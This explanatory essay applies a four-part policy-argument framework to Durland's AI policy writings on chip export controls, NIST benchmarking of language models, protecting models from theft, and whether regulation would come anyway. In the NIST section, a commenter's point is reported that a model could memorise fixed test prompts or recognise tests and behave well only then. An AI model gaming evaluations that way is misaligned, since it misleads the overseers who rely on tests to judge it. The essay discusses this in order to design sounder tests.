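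An experiment by Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, is closer to how people would use TUILS, because participants could reconsider their forecasts after thinking about the parts. In April 2019, 96 people forecast three events, such as whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. For the election question, they gave a direct probability, estimated May's chance of winning and the lowest chance at which she would call an election, and then gave a direct probability again.

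About 30% of the participants changed their forecasts, and the changed forecasts improved by an average of 0.05 on the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The gain is encouraging, but no comparison group reconsidered their forecasts without going through the parts, so reconsidering alone might explain it.

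The researchers also combined each person's two estimates by formula. Three of the four formulas beat the direct forecasts. The fourth, which assumed that May would certainly act if her chance of winning exceeded her threshold, did worse. Part of the improvement came from moving poorly informed forecasts towards 50%, and the formulas tended to make the weakest forecasters more accurate and the best less accurate.

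Results are also mixed when the task is to check a claim, which is nearer to what TUILS is for. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), four AI models judged how well reference texts supported answers. On one dataset, all four were 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate when they judged each answer as a whole than when they split it into separate claims. The gap came mainly from answers with only partial support. On another dataset, splitting was at least as accurate for every model.

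These studies support using the four claims as prompts more than they support multiplying numbers attached to them. A direct test of whether the prompts help would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant faults in policy proposals, ask one group to work through the four claims and another to spend the same time looking for problems however they liked, and count the faults each group found.

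## What the framework shows about Durland's AI policy arguments

Durland's Forum posts on the framework take their examples from tobacco policy, research topics and careers. He came closest to applying it to AI policy in *ARROS*, which uses the example of US export controls on advanced chips. He has also discussed AI policy in class memos, in comments and in a post about an abandoned research project, but he did not organize those arguments under the framework's four claims, so any attempt to do so is a reconstruction.

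### Chip export controls

The example in *ARROS* is set in September 2022. A critic says the government should wait because the planned controls would push China into making its own advanced chips, which would destroy America's leverage for future controls. Durland uses the four components to question this disadvantage but doesn't reach a verdict.

On implementation, Durland points out that the controls had some temporary exceptions for chip design and cloud computing access, so they may have been less strict than the critic assumed. On linkage, China might try to build its own industry and fail, as it had before. On counterfactuality, China had already been trying for years, and might continue without new controls if it expected an eventual Western crackdown. Significance depends on when leverage is most useful. Future chips will be more powerful, which is a reason to save the leverage,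 but by then China may already have chips good enough to pull ahead in AI research.

These questions are harder for the critic to answer together than separately. For the disadvantage to hold, China must be capable of building a chip industry but unlikely to build one without the new controls. Evidence that China is determined and capable therefore helps the critic's case on linkage but hurts it on counterfactuality. The critic also wants to delay the controls, not abandon them, so China would face the same pressure a little later. The harm is then only the head start China gets from facing that pressure sooner.

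### Should NIST measure language models?

Durland makes a fuller argument about AI policy in his memo on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He wrote it for a class and summarised it on the Forum under the name Marcel2, while people were arguing over the appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to NIST's AI Safety Institute. Durland doubted that NIST was suited to measuring complicated properties of language models, such as how persuasive they are.

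Durland thought some people overrated NIST because of its Facial Recognition Vendor Test, which measures how well companies' software identifies faces. Software that identifies faces can be checked against people's real names, but there may be no scoring method for persuasiveness that everyone would have to accept. The government also held millions of labelled face images, and it has no similar advantage with text. For most other abilities, private and academic benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) were ahead of the government's, such as Common Objects in Context for recognising things in pictures and SuperGLUE for language. Durland wasn't sure that the face test was technically better than its rivals either. Its main value might be that companies can't easily cheat on it, whereas anyone can look up the answers to a public test.

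He also criticised NIST's work on handwriting. NIST took its training examples from Census Bureau employees and its test examples from high-school students. The computer scientist Yann LeCun reworked the data into MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. Durland mentions the defence that NIST's split tested whether a model could cope with unfamiliar writers, but replies that most users preferred LeCun's version and that nobody needed to train a model on such a narrow group.

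The handwriting example is the weakest part of the case. One old decision about digits is poor evidence of what the agency's current staff can do. Testing software on people unlike those in its training data is also sensible if the software will be used on such people.

Durland proposed that the federal government instead fund private and academic benchmarks, for instance through prize competitions. He thought this would suit a field that moves much faster than government. His objections can be read as disputing the claim that "having NIST measure language models would produce reliable measurements, which is good". The table sorts them according to that reading and shows whether each one also counts against his alternative.

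| Component | Objection to relying on NIST | Does it also count against funding outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuality | Outsiders already produce better benchmarks | Yes, if they would build the same ones without federal money |
| Implementation | NIST is slow, has no special supply of text and did debatable work on handwriting | Much less |
| Linkage | Properties such as persuasiveness have no agreed right answer | Yes |
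| Significance | None, since Durland wants good measurements too | No |

Durland's best objection to NIST, the one under linkage, barely supports his alternative of paying outsiders. There is no right answer to how persuasive a model is, and offering a prize doesn't create one, so a university team would face the same difficulty as a government team. Having several teams try different methods at once might help, but that is a separate argument. The main argument for paying outsiders is that they can probably work faster, which falls under implementation.

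The alternative of offering prizes also has a counterfactuality problem. If outsiders already build better benchmarks than the government, some of the prize money would pay for work they would have done anyway. The money would make the most difference where companies have little commercial reason to build a test, such as a test for dangerous knowledge.

A chemical engineer who replied to Marcel2 raised a problem with writing such tests. An ordinary standard describes a procedure so exactly that different testers get the same result. For a language model, that would mean a fixed set of prompts, and the model could learn the answers. It could also learn to recognise when it was being tested and behave well only then, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The engineer concluded that passing such a test would reveal nothing useful. Better tests would have to be unpredictable, but an unpredictable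 test is hard to describe precisely enough for everyone to apply it the same way.

This is another objection on linkage, because NIST could do everything in the plan and still not get reliable measurements. The engineer overstates it, since failing a published test still reveals a fault in a model. Keeping the questions secret would stop developers from training models on them, although a model could still recognise a test. By Durland's own account of the face test, the government may have the advantage on secrecy, and a prize competition that published its benchmarks would lose that advantage. The government could combine the two approaches by paying outsiders to write tests and keeping the questions secret.

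Federal policy has since moved towards secret testing. Executive Order 14409 set up a classified framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409's Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*. Developers can't train a model on the questions if they never see them. Hacking is also easier to score than persuasion, because an attack either gets into a system or it doesn't, so Durland could still be right about persuasiveness even if these assessments work well. Government agencies run the process internally, but the Federation wants independent assessment, which could bring in some of the outside expertise that Durland favoured.

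### Protecting AI models from theft

In 2023 Durland wrote two class memos to a different agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), urging it to help prevent the theft of large AI models. The second, which he also posted as Marcel2, replaced a version with a 500-word limit. He argues that theft is attractive because models are expensive to train but cheap to run. Training GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing, but someone with a copy could run it on rented machines for less than $40 an hour. A thief could use a powerful model for cyberattacks or disinformation, and fear of leaks could discourage companies from giving safety researchers access.

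He adds that US chip controls give China more reason to steal models, because the controls make it harder for China to train its own. The example in *ARROS* doesn't include this disadvantage.

The memo's section on market failures addresses counterfactuality by giving reasons why companies might not protect their models well enough without CISA's help, even though the models are expensive property. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on people other than the company. A company that spends heavily on security may lose out to rivals that don't. The thief may use the model in a country such as China, where the company never expected many sales, so the theft costs it little profit. Companies may also prefer not to disclose break-ins.

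These are good reasons to expect too little protection, but they don't show how much companies would do on their own, and the size of the benefit depends on that. If companies would stop nine in ten thefts anyway, CISA could prevent at most the remaining one in ten.

The memo is weaker on linkage. It recommends that CISA study the risk, hire people who understand AI security, bring AI companies into its information-sharing programmes and work with NIST on security standards. Most of this would better inform the government, but the memo says less about how that would prevent theft. CISA and other agencies could require federal bodies that produce or house large models to meet the standards, but companies own most of the models that a thief would want.

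A footnote suggests a stronger measure, classifying companies that make models like GPT-4 as part of the country's critical IT infrastructure. Durland told Forum readers that this might be the memo's most important suggestion, though he hadn't had the time or space to explore it.

Durland's trust in NIST here is compatible with his later doubts. Engineers can exactly specify one of the security measures he has in mind, hardware that limits the flow of data out of a system, but they can't do the same for persuasiveness.

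Durland warned readers that he did not "confidently endorse all of the claims and recommendations". He had been rushed and didn't know the field well, and less than halfway through he realised that CISA might be the wrong agency to write to. In the framework's terms, that last point is a doubt about implementation, because a plan given to the wrong agency may never be carried out.

### Whether regulation would come anyway

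Counterfactuality can also be a reason not to campaign for AI regulation. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) argued that substantial regulation would probably come by default. He pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, the UK's AI safety summit and a hearing in Congress. He thought advances in language models had prompted these more than any special push from effective altruists had. He therefore urged effective altruists to focus on making regulation thoughtful and well targeted.

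Durland replied on 6 November 2023. He agreed that the previous few weeks should give pause to people who thought governments would do nothing useful. But he wanted case studies, or base rates for how often political talk of this kind had led to real action. He still worried that action on AI would "get delayed, watered down, and/or diverted to less-existential risks", and that the government would then move on to the next crisis.

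His reply fits the words "to a similar extent" in the definition of counterfactuality. Even if a law is coming anyway, a campaign makes a difference if it brings the law forward by five years, keeps its requirements strict or keeps it aimed at the worst risks. Barnett could accept the last two, since he wanted people to work on the quality of regulation. They therefore disagree less than it seems, and mostly about delay and whether politicians will lose interest.

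Another commenter under Barnett's post, Ulrik Horn, suggested that governments may have been moving partly because of work that effective altruists had done and funded. If he is right, the current trend already includes the effects of campaigning, so anyone who extends it to predict what would happen without campaigners would underestimate what campaigning achieves.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. This supports Barnett's view that governments would act. But only about one bill in eight became law, and the subjects ranged from deepfakes and biased decision-making to rogue AI, so the totals don't show how much lawmakers did about the extreme risks that concerned Durland. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Executive Order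 14409 continued earlier efforts at voluntary regulation, which is closer to the watered-down action he feared.

*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* gives Barnett's forecast of a 60–90% chance that the United States will adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035, a deadline that is still years away. The figures for state bills also don't supply the base rate Durland asked for, which would have to come from how often a burst of hearings and summits about other technologies led to strict rules within a few years.

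Durland has asked for similar evidence about the danger itself. As Marcel2, he proposed spending up to $20,000 on a dataset of past warnings that a new technology would cause a catastrophe. The dataset would record, for example, whether the people building the technology shared the fear. Sceptics often compare worries about AI to old panics about bicycles and electricity. Durland thinks this comparison leaves out technologies that people had good reason to fear, such as nuclear weapons.

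Any claim that a law would prevent an AI catastrophe fails on counterfactuality if no catastrophe is coming, however good the law. Durland noticed that people often argue about who has the burden of proof. Some say that a risk above 1% is an extraordinary claim, while others say it is extraordinary to be more than 99% sure that nothing will go wrong. He would rather ask which past cases building human-level AI most resembles, and how often those turned out to be dangerous. The framework places this disagreement under counterfactuality, but people who choose different past cases will still give different answers.

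### A map of policy arguments

Durland also tried to build a tool for collecting AI policy arguments. *Research + Reality Graphing to Support AI Policy (and more)* describes one to two months of work on a diagram whose main items were policy proposals, claims, research questions and facts about the world that could vary. Lines showed how the items were related. Durland wanted the diagram to help people in AI safety decide whether to support, oppose or ignore proposals such as restricting US-China collaboration on AI. He thought a good one could plausibly save a researcher more than half the time needed to review an unfamiliar literature. He imagined a team of about 20 interns and junior researchers maintaining it with little supervision.

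A map of this kind has a different purpose from the four claims. For example, one objection to requiring interpretability (the ability to work out how an AI model reaches its outputs) is that interpretability research could speed up the development of more powerful AI. Someone using the map could find this objection, the replies to it and the questions still open, but could not tell from the map alone whether the objection was right.

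To test the objection, they could ask whether AI would advance just as fast anyway, whether the rule would lead to more of this research, whether the research would speed up AI, and how bad that would be. Someone who had only the four questions might never have thought of the objection. A map can also show that two arguments depend on the same assumption, which would help them spot double counting that the four questions don't reveal.

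The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, rejected Durland's grant application. He stopped work on the map, although he still thought the idea worth exploring. After years of projects that, in his words, "ultimately nobody cared about", he no longer trusted himself to tell which ones were valuable. One commenter was sorry that he was giving up. Another congratulated him on not joining the many brilliant people who had spent years on similar tools, usually with marginal results. He later put an interactive version online and, posting as Marcel2, said that the original post had received almost no feedback.

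The second commenter's objection is mainly about linkage, since people had built such tools before and the benefits had rarely followed. Durland's partial answer was that similar projects emphasized numerical estimates too much early on, which might deter contributors, and that a map of ideas would attract them more easily. But he had no evidence that researchers would use his map, and his suggestion that it might save half their time was a guess. He argued that even slight improvements in policy could have enormous value if they reduced the risk of human extinction, but the map could bring such improvements only if people used it. He also admitted that the potential value didn't guarantee the project was worth its cost.
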